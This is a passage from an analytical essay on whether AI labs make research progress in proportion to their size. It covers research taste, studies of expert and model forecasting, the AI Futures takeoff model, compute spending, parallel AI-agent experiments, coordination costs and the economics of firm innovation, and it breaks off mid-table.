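Research taste acts as a multiplier on compute, according to *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it in language models. Taste includes both choosing what problem to work on (strategic taste) and choosing how to attack it (tactical taste).

Suppose a small lab runs 100 experiments and 5 per cent succeed, while a large lab runs 1,000 and 1 per cent succeed. The small lab has five successes and the large lab has ten, so ten times as many experiments produce only twice as many successes. If the large lab's success rate fell to 0.5 per cent, it would have no more successes than the small lab.

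A large lab's lower hit rate doesn't necessarily mean it has worse judgement. Suppose a small lab and a large lab have the same list of 1,000 ideas, of which 20 would work, and both can rank the list well enough to get ten of those 20 into the top 100. The small lab tests the top 100 and makes ten finds, a hit rate of 10 per cent. The large lab tests the whole list and makes 20, a hit rate of 2 per cent. It runs ten times as many experiments and makes only twice as many finds, even though the labs are equally skilled. If neither lab could rank ideas at all, the small lab would make two finds on average and the large one 20, which is the proportional difference expected if research were random.

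Taste can therefore keep larger labs from progressing proportionally faster even when every lab has the same amount of it, if good ideas are limited. Labs with taste try their best ideas first, and a larger lab has to go further down the list. Less-than-proportional returns to size would then be evidence that taste exists, but not that small labs have more of it. If the large lab's extra staff also gave it ten times as many ideas of the same quality, it could test the top 1,000 of 10,000, and its hit rate would be as high as the small lab's.

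### Luck and ability over a career

Researchers who study scientific careers have found that both luck and lasting differences between people affect success. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed the equal-odds rule, which holds that a creator's successes are on average proportional to the number of works they produce. People are most likely to produce their best work in their most productive years, but only because they make more attempts then.

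In *Science* in 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues reported that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same random timing across several creative fields. It also reports that people's successes differ widely in size, and uses the 2016 paper's model to explain how both can be true. In that model, the impact of a work is *Q* × *p*, where *p* is a luck factor drawn afresh for every work and *Q* is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career. A high *Q* requires consistently good work, not just one great success.

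Small differences in *Q* can produce large differences in hit rate. Suppose the logarithm of the luck factor follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and define a hit as a work good enough that a typical scientist produces one in a hundred attempts. A scientist with twice the typical *Q*, whose work is twice as good on average, would then produce about five in a hundred. This is the same fivefold difference in hit rate that cut the large lab's advantage from ten to two.

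The equal-odds rule mainly describes what happens when the same person makes more attempts, so it gives only limited support to the proportional prediction. The personal factor implies that people who make the same number of attempts can have very different numbers of hits. If the same is true of labs, a lab's size is a better guide to how much it would gain by expanding than to whether it is ahead of another lab.

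The evidence for *Q* is open to dispute because it comes largely from citations and similar measures of impact. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that the 2016 findings can be explained without differences in talent. In his model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of the references in them, so papers that already have citations collect more. The original model didn't fit the careers data, but simulations of an upgraded version gave results similar to the real data. Even if *Q* reflects real ability, a scientist could have a high *Q* because of good equipment, good students or clear writing rather than a talent for choosing experiments.

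### Whether experts can pick the winner

A more direct way to test taste is to show researchers two ideas and ask which will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked this of 25 experts in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Each pair consisted of two methods that a published paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, or standard tests, and the researchers counted the method that won on more benchmarks as better. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs from summaries that left out the results, taking about nine minutes per pair.

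The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), no better than flipping a coin. This doesn't rule out some skill, because with so few pairs, a panel whose true accuracy was 60 per cent would do this badly about one time in twelve. But the experts' agreement with each other is little sign of taste either. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75 per cent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between reviewers at a major conference. However, each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69 per cent of the time.

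Wen and colleagues also combined the answers of the best expert on each topic, which gave an accuracy of 60 per cent. They picked these experts using the same 45 pairs, so luck could account for the score. Each topic had nine pairs on average, and the best of five people guessing independently on nine pairs would typically get about 69 per cent right. The study therefore gives no evidence that some experts choose better than others.

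Wen and colleagues found evidence that experimental results were partly predictable. They trained GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of research ideas and let it consult older papers. Before this training it was right about half the time, and afterwards it picked the winner in 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs. On the experts' 45 pairs it got 29 right, or 64.4 per cent, only seven more than the experts. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. The large test is much stronger evidence than either of the small ones, although Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the system relies on superficial features of the descriptions.

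Moderate skill at forecasting the quality of ideas can save a lab some experiments, but it can't replace running many of them. As an example, assume that the quality of ideas and the forecasts of it both follow bell curves. A forecaster who identifies the better of two ideas 77 per cent of the time, and uses that skill to pick one idea out of ten, will choose one about 1.15 standard deviations better than average. A lab with no forecasting skill would have to test five random ideas and keep the best to do as well. With an accuracy of 60 per cent, the forecaster's pick is only about 0.5 standard deviations better than average, which is slightly worse than the better of two random ideas.

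The experts' failure doesn't show that researchers at AI labs have no taste. The ideas in the pairs were good enough to appear in papers, so the test couldn't measure how well experts reject hopeless ones. A researcher who has worked on a problem for months also knows far more about it than someone who has spent nine minutes reading a summary. And the study tested only one part of taste, the ability to choose between finished proposals. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how research produces knowledge, compares this ability to a food critic's and the ability to come up with good proposals to a chef's.

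In another test of critics' judgement, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned research ideas to 43 researchers, who spent 103 hours on average carrying them out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model the other 24. Reviewers had already scored the ideas on paper, and newly recruited reviewers scored the finished projects. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, the AI ideas fell from 6.0 on paper to 4.1 once carried out, while the human ideas stayed at about 4.8.

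The first reviewers thus judged the human ideas correctly on average, but they were much worse at telling which ones would do well. The scores given to each idea before and after correlated only weakly in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was even moderately negative, so the ideas that excited reviewers most tended to disappoint. The correlations may be weak partly because reviewers differed from one another, rather than because they lacked foresight, and with 19 and 24 ideas the estimates are imprecise. But a lab that let these reviewers pick its experiments would have favoured the AI ideas, which turned out no better than the human ones and perhaps worse.

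Researchers also disagree about what is worth trying. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals written by a language model. The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgements made with strong confidence, but these were only 65 of 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals with a large difference in score, and estimated agreement on the resulting test at 77 per cent.

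Nobody carried out the proposals, so we don't know who was right. Low agreement is compatible with some skill. If two people are each right 62 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, they are both right or both wrong, and so agree, only 53 per cent of the time. High agreement could also come from shared prejudices, so the increase in agreement after discussion is only weak evidence that talking about proposals helps researchers choose better ones.

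These studies suggest that people have at most modest skill at judging ideas from a written description, at least when the ideas are already plausible. They provide much less evidence about how much the best researchers differ from the rest, and comparisons between labs depend on that difference.

### How the AI Futures model measures taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), the update from Kokotajlo's group, quantifies differences in research taste. It models research effort as taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and compute, so doubling the value of each experiment increases research effort as much as doubling throughput.

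In the model, researchers' taste follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by about 1.5, so a researcher at the 90th percentile has a taste of 1.7 and one at the 99th has a taste of 2.7.

If these figures are right, a large lab of median researchers would progress 2.7 times as fast as a small lab made up entirely of one-in-a-thousand researchers, provided the large lab ran ten times as many experiments. But the modellers call many of their parameters intuitive guesses, and the survey they cite to support the shape of the distribution had only twelve respondents. Another forecaster has guessed that the very best researchers have about ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile. A gap that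 wide could make up for a tenfold difference in size.

The model uses the average taste of everyone in the lab, so replacing one median researcher out of 1,000 with one of the very best would raise the lab's taste by only about 0.25 per cent. One critic objected that the best researchers add more because they can set the direction for everyone else. If one such person chose all the lab's experiments, the lab's taste could rise from about 1.1, the average of the distribution, to 3.7. The modellers had meant to replace the simple average but ran out of time. They also noted that a more realistic version would have to track how much compute each person controls.

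If one person can direct a whole lab, a lab of any size needs only one excellent director. Taste would then vary between labs regardless of size. On average, large labs would progress in proportion to the number of experiments they run, but a small lab with an exceptional director could progress several times faster than its size would suggest.

Taste matters more in the model once AI systems do all the coding, because compute then limits how many experiments they can run. Progress can still accelerate if the systems' taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the modellers' median settings, taste improves too slowly for this, and each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38 per cent of their simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99%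 AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also names superhuman taste and full automation of coding as drivers of the AI Futures results.

### Buying taste and building it

Even if skill in choosing experiments matters a great deal, small labs won't necessarily have more of it, because large labs can hire skilled researchers. A researcher who raises the share of experiments that succeed from 1 to 2 per cent adds one success a year at a lab that runs 100 experiments a year, and ten at a lab that runs 1,000. The large lab can therefore afford to pay that researcher much more. If researchers simply went to the highest bidder, the most skilled would end up at the largest labs, and progress would then increase more than proportionally with lab size.

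But a large lab may also need more of these people. Suppose one person can direct 50 experiments a year, so the small lab needs two directors and the large lab needs 20, and each lab hires the best from its own pool of 1,000 candidates. If taste varies as much as it does in the AI Futures model, the small lab's directors would have an average taste of about 3.9 and the large lab's about 2.8. The large lab would then run ten times as many experiments and make about seven times as much progress.

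Labs must also be able to recognise good taste to hire researchers who have it. A candidate's record is a noisy guide, because even a threefold difference in hit rate can fail to show after 100 experiments. Interviewers who disagree about which proposals are good will probably also disagree about who has good taste. A large lab's money therefore helps only to the extent that the lab can identify the right people and is willing to let them decide which experiments to run.

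Labs can develop taste as well as hire for it. *You can't skip exploration* describes taste as capital that researchers accumulate through experience in a particular field. General habits such as open-mindedness carry over between fields, but a newcomer has no instinct for which experiments on an unfamiliar material will be informative. If so, a lab that runs more experiments gets better at choosing them, so its size and taste are not separate advantages.

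If a lab's hit rate rises even slightly as it learns from more experiments, its progress would grow more than proportionally with the number of experiments it runs. For example, if the hit rate rises as the 0.1 power of the number of experiments a lab has learned from, a lab that learns from ten times as many experiments has a hit rate about 26 per cent higher and makes about 12.6 times as much progress. The lab gets this benefit only if its researchers hear about one another's results, since a researcher who follows 50 experiments a year learns from 50 whether the lab runs 100 or 1,000.

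Small labs can also learn from experiments they didn't run. GPT-4.1 learned to predict outcomes from published comparisons alone, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to results from public leaderboards. *You can't skip exploration* argues that people usually learn more from doing research than from reading about it, but labs of every size can still learn from what others publish.

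The random timing of scientists' best work seems to count against the idea that experience builds taste. If researchers steadily got better at choosing experiments, their best papers should tend to come late. One possible explanation is that taste also loses value, because intuitions about what works go out of date as a field moves on. The essay argues that this happens especially fast in AI. Researchers might then have to keep learning just to stay as good as they were. This would favour labs that can regularly run near-frontier experiments, because a small lab's researchers would be relying on intuitions formed on older or smaller models.

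## How staff and compute turn into useful experiments

Even if every experiment had the same chance of success, a lab with ten times the money would progress ten times as fast only if it also ran ten times as many useful experiments. Every lab spends part of its money on other things, some labs pay more per experiment than others, and some experiments only repeat what a colleague has already found.

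An invented case shows how much this can matter. A large lab has a budget of 1,000 units and a small one has 100. The large lab has customers to serve and spends 40 per cent of its budget on research, while the small lab has no product and spends 90 per cent. The large lab tests its ideas on bigger models, so each experiment uses two units, compared with one at the small lab. A fifth of the large lab's experiments duplicate another team's work. Everyone in the small lab knows what the others are doing, so nobody duplicates work.

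| | Large lab | Small lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Research spending | 400 | 90 | 4.4 |
| Experiments | 200 | 90 | 2.2 |
| Experiments without duplicates | 160 | 90 | 1.8 |

With equal chances of success, the large lab would progress 1.8 times as fast as the small one. But this result depends heavily on the shares, which are invented. The ratio would be 4 if both labs spent the same share on research, 3.6 if their experiments cost the same, and 2.2 if the large lab avoided duplicates.

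### What customers leave for research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote several of the most influential papers in AI, used similar reasoning to defend the chances of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company he co-founded. By November 2025, SSI had raised $3 billion and had no product. In an interview that month, *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked him how SSI could tell good ideas from brittle ones without the compute that other leading labs have.

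Sutskever replied that SSI's rivals have raised more money, but that the difference in research compute "becomes a lot smaller" after subtracting what they spend on their products. He said much of their money pays for inference, which means running finished models for users. They also need many engineers and salespeople, and they have to devote a lot of their research to product features.

Patel answered that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. That was more in one year than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever didn't dispute the figure, but said that what matters is how a lab uses its compute, and that the larger labs split theirs among many more projects and kinds of data.

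Patel's figure already excludes inference, so Sutskever's point about inference doesn't reduce it. If SSI spread its $3 billion over three years and put 90 per cent into research, it would have $0.9 billion a year, about a sixth of what OpenAI spends on experiments. SSI would also have to pay its researchers out of that money, which would leave less for experiments.

Splitting compute among projects doesn't reduce the total number of experiments a lab runs. If OpenAI divided its experiments equally among six projects, SSI could nearly match it on any one of them, but OpenAI would still run about six times as many experiments as SSI overall. The split helps a small lab that focuses on one project, but the proportional prediction is about a lab's total progress. Splitting lowers OpenAI's total only if some projects, such as product features, yield little that counts as progress.

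### What an experiment costs

Sutskever also argued that a lab doesn't need the largest computers to test a new idea. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed only two GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used at most 64 GPUs each. Sutskever guessed that those 64 were equivalent to about two of today's GPUs.

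Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers showed that it worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So inventing the transformer took little compute, but finding out how good it was took far more.

If a lab has to test ideas near the frontier, a bigger budget may not buy it more tests. If a useful test needs 1 per cent of the main model's compute, a lab that spends as much on research as on training that model can afford 100 tests, whether its research budget is $10 million or $10 billion. The richer lab learns about larger models, which is valuable, but it doesn't get more chances at a discovery.

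Readers debated this under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about SlowCorp and NormalCorp that Ryan Greenblatt wrote with Eli Lifland's help. Greenblatt had pointed out that the compute used for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet and 2025, so the field has already worked with very different ratios of machines to people. One reader replied that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown in that time. The reader doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could have produced today's reasoning models, because such small models may be too weak to show whether the ideas behind them work.

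Greenblatt suggested that a lab could aim for a smaller main model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this might mean giving up a factor of a thousand in training compute, which he equated with a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That would be a large loss at today's pace, but worthwhile if the extra experiments sped up research enough.

Small tests can also mislead. Sholto Douglas told Patel that changes which help small models sometimes hurt large ones. SkyPilot, which makes open-source software for running jobs on rented processors, saw something similar on a tiny scale. It had an AI agent improve a small language model through five-minute training runs on two kinds of chip, the H100 and the faster H200. The H200 completed about 9 per cent more training steps per run, and even this small difference changed which settings worked best. One value for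 the final learning rate sometimes beat another on the H100 but consistently did worse than it on the H200.

Labs can save money by testing ideas in stages. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a plan in which a swarm of AI agents tunes small models and promotes the most promising ideas to progressively larger ones (Fortune, 2026). SkyPilot's agent adopted a simple version of this without being told to, screening ten or more ideas on H100s and then retesting the best two or three on H200s.

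A lab can save a lot of compute by testing ideas in small experiments first and running larger ones only on the best. Testing 1,000 ideas with 1 unit of compute each, the best 100 with 10 units each and the best ten with 100 units each takes 3,000 units. Testing every idea at the largest size would take 100,000. But this helps only if the small tests rank ideas well enough that the good ones survive.

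### Trials that repeat one another

Without coordination, a larger lab wastes a larger share of its experiments on duplicates. If researchers pick independently and at random from 1,000 ideas worth trying, a lab that runs 100 experiments covers about 95 different ideas on average, and one that runs 1,000 covers about 632. Ten times as many experiments cover only about 6.6 times as many ideas. A shared list of what people have tried would remove this loss.

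A list doesn't help when different experiments fail for the same reason. The lab in the earlier example, which based a year's experiments on one hunch, had only a 10 per cent chance of any success. If it had divided them among ten unrelated hunches, each with the same chance, at least one would have had a 65 per cent chance of being right. A lab that needs to solve one particular problem is therefore much better off testing ten hunches.

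Patel asked Sutskever how much a lab would gain from making copies of him. Sutskever expected diminishing returns and wasn't sure how much the copies would add, because a lab wants people who think differently. He also said that the success of scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas".

With AI agents, researchers can measure how much extra copies of the same worker improve results. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared different numbers of agents on the same task, counting only the best score from each group. Twenty agents, each working alone, achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the gain that about 100 achieved, depending on the task.

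Luck alone also produces diminishing returns, so these results don't prove that the copies shared the same blind spots. If the scores were independent draws from an exponential distribution, the best of 20 agents would on average achieve 62 per cent of the gain over a single agent that the best of 100 would. With a bell curve, it would be about 75 per cent. Only the tasks near the top of the range show returns clearly worse than independent draws from a thin-tailed distribution would give.

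Working in teams helped the agents. Between 10 and 20 agents, each additional agent raised the score by 1.27 per cent when they worked in teams and by 0.64 per cent when they worked alone. When the researchers divided 100 copies of one model into teams of different sizes, medium-sized teams did better than 100 separate agents or a single team of 100.

### Experiments that have to wait

If experiments take a week and each round depends on the results of the last, a lab can fit in 52 rounds a year, however many machines it has. A large lab can use its extra machines only to run more experiments in each round.

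How much a lab loses by running experiments in parallel depends on whether it can combine their findings. Suppose each experiment tries a change to the current best design, and the changes' effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. A lab that runs one experiment per round and keeps the change if it helps gains an average of 0.40 standard deviations per round. A lab that runs ten per round and keeps only the best change gains 1.54, or 3.9 times as much. If it could run the ten one after another, building on each success, it would gain 4.0.

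The loss disappears when the ten changes don't conflict, because the lab can then keep every one that helps and gain 4.0 from a single round. The loss is greater when researchers use each result to choose the next trial. In the earlier learning-rate example, ten trials in sequence achieved as much as about 150 run at once.

Trammell argues that a field can only absorb a limited amount of research effort at any moment. In his example, a factory that makes robots won't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Standard models of economic growth allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they still imply that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress, however short the time.

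In Trammell's model, effective research effort equals the total input of researchers and equipment, up to a ceiling set by what he calls parallelization technology. This is the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Examples include software that lets teams of AI agents work on one project and a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to a factory at once. Once a lab reaches the ceiling, adding researchers doesn't increase effective effort until these tools improve.

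He thinks the ceiling has rarely held research back, because such tools improved quickly enough. His argument therefore has little bearing on whether a lab of 4,000 people outperforms one of 400 today. It matters more if AI makes the number of researchers grow extremely fast. If the ceiling rose as fast as research inputs, it would make no difference. If it rose more slowly, progress would accelerate more slowly. If it rose only fast enough to support ordinary growth, research could speed up and then stop accelerating.

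In the slow-corporations thought experiment, SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and only a week to use as much computing as NormalCorp uses in a year. If NormalCorp could match that week's output in a tenth of a year or less, as Greenblatt guessed, SlowCorp would progress at most about five times as fast as NormalCorp, despite having 50 times the chips. The thought experiment ignores any difficulty in spreading computations over more chips, so the shortfall comes entirely from SlowCorp's staff, who are fewer and less skilled and have less time. A lab with 50 times as many people and chips should do better than SlowCorp.

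The essay adds a third company, AutomatedCorp, which represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. It has 50 years, 200,000 researchers as good as the world's best hundred, and 200,000 chips, which gives it the same total computing as the others. Greenblatt argues that if cutting researchers' time by a factor of 50 would greatly slow progress, multiplying it by 50 should greatly speed it up. He guesses that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. To allow for crowding, he assumes that AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold increase in staff helps only about as much as the fivefold increase from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

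The two changes may not mirror each other. Greenblatt illustrates this objection with wheat farming, where a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water harvests much less, but one with a hundred times as much harvests hardly any more. He doubts that AI research is like this, because its compute has already grown so much relative to its staff. But that growth took more than a decade, and researchers adapted their methods along the way. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per person, compared with NormalCorp's 2,500, and no methods for using them. Some of its failure would come from the change being so sudden, so readers who judge by SlowCorp may overestimate how much extra time would help AutomatedCorp.

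### The same search on one processor and on many

Trammell suggests replacing intuitions with an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model efficiently, and researchers measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Several research teams have run similar experiments.

In Karpathy's autoresearch project, an AI agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. The standard version runs one experiment at a time on one GPU. SkyPilot gave a single agent 16 GPUs, and it ran about 90 experiments an hour instead of about ten. The agent reached its best result in about 8 hours, compared with an estimated 72 hours on one GPU.

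Sixteen times the hardware brought a ninefold speedup. But SkyPilot simulated the one-GPU run, and its 72 hours is the time about 720 experiments would take at ten an hour. The comparison doesn't show whether a real agent on one GPU, seeing each result before choosing its next experiment, would have needed fewer experiments. SkyPilot also promotes running such jobs in parallel, so independent evidence would be useful.

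Red Hat (2026), a software company, ran autoresearch in its standard form and improved the model's error measure by 2.3 per cent in 198 experiments. SkyPilot's agent, running 10 to 13 experiments at a time, improved it by 2.2 per cent in its first 200 or so. From this rough comparison, parallel experiments seem to have been about as useful as sequential ones on this problem, although the two companies' set-ups may have differed in ways that affected the result.

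SkyPilot's agent made about three-quarters of its total improvement in those first 200 experiments. By the end, each additional experiment improved the result by less than a hundredth of a per cent. A company that ran three or four times that many experiments on this problem would have made only about a third more progress, mostly because the good ideas ran out.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions, using one, four and eight GPUs, and scored them by the percentage of human entrants they would have beaten. Each GPU had its own agent. The agents normally shared a pool of solutions, and each took one or two from the pool and tried to improve or combine them. In one version, eight agents shared nothing and always started from scratch.

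| | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs, shared pool | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs, shared pool | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, nothing shared | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four GPUs did as well in 3 hours as one GPU did in 24, so the speedup was about eightfold, more than proportional to the hardware. After 72 hours, the eight agents that shared nothing were hardly ahead of the single agent. Doubling the GPUs from four to eight made no clear difference at any point, since each score is uncertain by about 3.5 points.

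At the same total compute of 144 GPU-hours, the eight GPUs with a shared pool were 7.5 points ahead of the single GPU, even though the single GPU's agent could use every earlier result, which should have given it an advantage. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think the single agent kept refining a mediocre solution, while the larger group kept several alternatives available. Running experiments in sequence is therefore better only if the searcher will abandon its current approach.

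The researchers also fitted a formula in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents multiplied by the logarithm of the time. By this formula, 80 agents would match eight agents' 24-hour result in about four and a half hours, roughly five times as fast. That is a long extrapolation, because the fit covers only one to eight agents. The fivefold speedup happens to agree with Sholto Douglas's guess about the effect of ten times the compute.

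Results on a robot task vary as much. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote programs for a robot to make toast and practised in separate copies of the robot's environment. Four agents scored 92.2 per cent after 4.9 hours, while one agent with more practice runs scored 63.3 per cent after 13.7 hours. With a different AI system, two agents took 9.2 hours to match what one achieved in 14.2 hours, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. These are single comparisons on one task, so luck may explain much of the difference between them.

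### The cost of coordination

In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, the unit's head, wrote in a memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). He added that each person would have more responsibility and influence.

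Meta's cuts affected its research, product and infrastructure teams. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they didn't affect TBD Lab, a smaller new group that included many of Meta's highly paid recent hires. Meta wasn't short of money, as it had promised to invest $72 billion in AI that year (Fortune, 2025).

Wang's explanation fits the idea that large teams lose time to coordination, but a memo announcing layoffs is weak evidence for that idea. SiliconANGLE also cited an anonymous source saying that Wang considered the unit bloated. Semafor's *Meta to lay off 600 workers from its AI division* (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, worried that its spending had not brought rapid progress. Meta may have wanted to remove people whose work it valued less, which a company of any size could do.

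Researchers in larger groups may spend more of their time on coordination. If keeping up with each colleague takes 0.1 per cent of a researcher's time, for example, people in a group of ten lose about 1 per cent of their week, people in a group of 100 lose about 10 per cent, and people in a group of 500 lose about half. Beyond that size, each new hire reduces the total time left for research. Labs can avoid this by dividing people into teams that mostly ignore one another, but those teams are then more likely to duplicate work.

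AI agents can delay one another when they share hardware. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that ran over a thousand agent sessions at once, with agents queuing to test their programs on shared GPUs. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13 per cent of the time. Each agent reserved a GPU while it was still preparing its program on an ordinary processor. After the engineers moved this preparation out of the reserved time and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many programs an hour on the same GPUs.

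More agents would only have lengthened that queue. The engineers didn't test this by varying the number of agents, and some of the 3.6-fold increase may have come from other improvements made around the same time. But the case shows that a lab can have plenty of researchers and idle machines and still run few experiments.

In *Athanor* (2026), a four-day project in which AI agents ran their own research on training methods, GPUs were the bottleneck. The agents spent 87 per cent of their time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6 per cent reasoning. The project cost about $11,800, with 91 per cent spent on GPU time and the rest on running the agents. The GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1 per cent of the time, so more agents could hardly have increased the number of experiments, though they might have improved the choice of experiments.

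Agents can also handle parallel work badly. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested AI agents on real research problems, and in one version the agent could launch several training runs at once. One agent started three runs, saw no output, took this as a sign of failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Agents that could run jobs in parallel spent their time sorting out such problems and did worse than agents that ran one job at a time.

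### What a large lab can share

Size also has advantages that the invented case leaves out. A better tool helps every experiment that uses it, so a lab that runs more experiments can justify spending more on tools. Suppose a new system costs 50 units to build and lets a lab run 20 per cent more experiments for the same money. The large lab, with 400 units for research, would gain by building it, because the remaining 350 would buy as much as 420 did before. The small lab, with 90 units, would lose, because the remaining 40 would buy only as much as 48 did before.

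Like tools, failed experiments save more effort in a lab with more researchers, provided everyone can see the results. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of AI agents built on this principle. The standard team has nine agents, which record every result in a shared log, keep a list of dead ends and criticise one another's proposals before running them. On Karpathy's language-model task, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65.

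The team's advantage was greater once the easy improvements had been made. Starting from a model it had already improved, the team found seven more improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments. Both used the same underlying AI model, but the team also put more thought into each experiment, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), a single agent on the same kind of task also made moderate improvements and then stalled. The groups in that study had help from a more advanced model, so comparing them with the single agent is less useful.

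Agents can share methods without anyone telling them to. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent ran experiments on its own physical robot, and the agents copied and merged one another's successful training recipes. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly shortened the time needed to find a reliable method.

These results show what human labs could achieve with good sharing, but they don't measure how much sharing happens. People need time to read one another's results, and newcomers may need months to learn what their colleagues already know. Trammell notes that AIs doing research could start with the same knowledge as their colleagues and exchange code and experiment logs directly. He expects this to bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many can usefully work together.

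The large lab's advantage in the invented case would rise from 1.8 to about 3.4 if sharing saved it as many experiments as it saved the team in *AutoScientists* and the small lab got no such benefit. But small labs can use the same methods when others publish them. Autoresearch and SkyPilot's software are free, and SkyPilot put the cost of its 910 experiments at under $300.

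## Company size and discovery outside AI

There are only a few large AI labs, and they publish little about the experiments they run. Other industries have thousands of companies and decades of public records. Economists have compared how many patents, products and new drugs these companies produce with how many people they employ or how much they spend on research and development (R&D).

### Why growth might not depend on size

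*Innovating Firms and Aggregate Innovation* (Klette and Kortum, 2002) introduced the economic model that predicts larger companies make proportionally more discoveries. It treats a company as a collection of products. The company's discoveries arrive at random, as a Poisson process, and each one lets it take over a product from a rival by making a better version. Rivals take products from it in the same way, and a company that loses its last product closes.

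In *Innovation and Firm Dynamics*, Mukoyama (2017) models a company with *n* products that wants to make *I* discoveries a year. Mukoyama assumes that the cost of its research doubles if *n* and *I* both double, so the cost per product depends only on *d* = *I*/*n*, the number of discoveries per product. Every product earns the same profit and is therefore worth the same amount. A company does more research until one more discovery costs as much as a product is worth. For a given *d*, neither amount depends on *n*, so large and small companies choose the same *d*.

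If rivals take each product at a rate of *m* a year, the company on average gains *d* × *n* products a year and loses *m* × *n*. Its expected growth rate is *d* − *m*, whatever its size, a pattern economists call Gibrat's law.

Suppose *d* is 0.07 and *m* is 0.10. A company with 10 products gains 0.7 a year on average and loses 1, while a company with 100 gains 7 and loses 10. Both shrink by 3 per cent a year on average, and new companies take over the products they lose.

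Discoveries are proportional to size in this model because of the assumption about costs, not because they are random. The number of products represents the knowledge a company has built up, so a company with ten times the products can do ten times the research at the same cost per discovery. A company that does more research without more knowledge gets diminishing returns. In Klette and Kortum's formula, discoveries depend on research raised to one power times products raised to another, and the two powers add up to 1. If both powers are a half, a company with ten times the research and ten times the products makes ten times as many discoveries, while one with ten times the research but the same number of products makes about 3.2 times as many. An AI lab that raises ten times as much money in a year doesn't also get ten times the accumulated knowledge.

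In *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, Akcigit and Kerr (2018) show that the link between company size and discovery depends heavily on the cost assumption. Discoveries also arrive at random in their basic model, but owning more products doesn't make it cheaper to find new ones. A company with 100 products therefore adds no more new products in a year than a company with one, although it makes far more improvements to its existing products.

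### New products at French manufacturers

*Creative Destruction through Innovation Bursts* (Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues, 2025) tested Klette and Kortum's prediction with 2010 to 2019 records from French manufacturers with at least 20 employees or 5 million euros in revenue. The records divide products into about 4,500 kinds. The paper counted a product as new if the company earned revenue from it that year but not the year before.

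| Products the company already makes | New products a year, per existing product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.070 |
| 4–5 | 0.061 |
| 6–8 | 0.058 |
| More than 8 | 0.084 |

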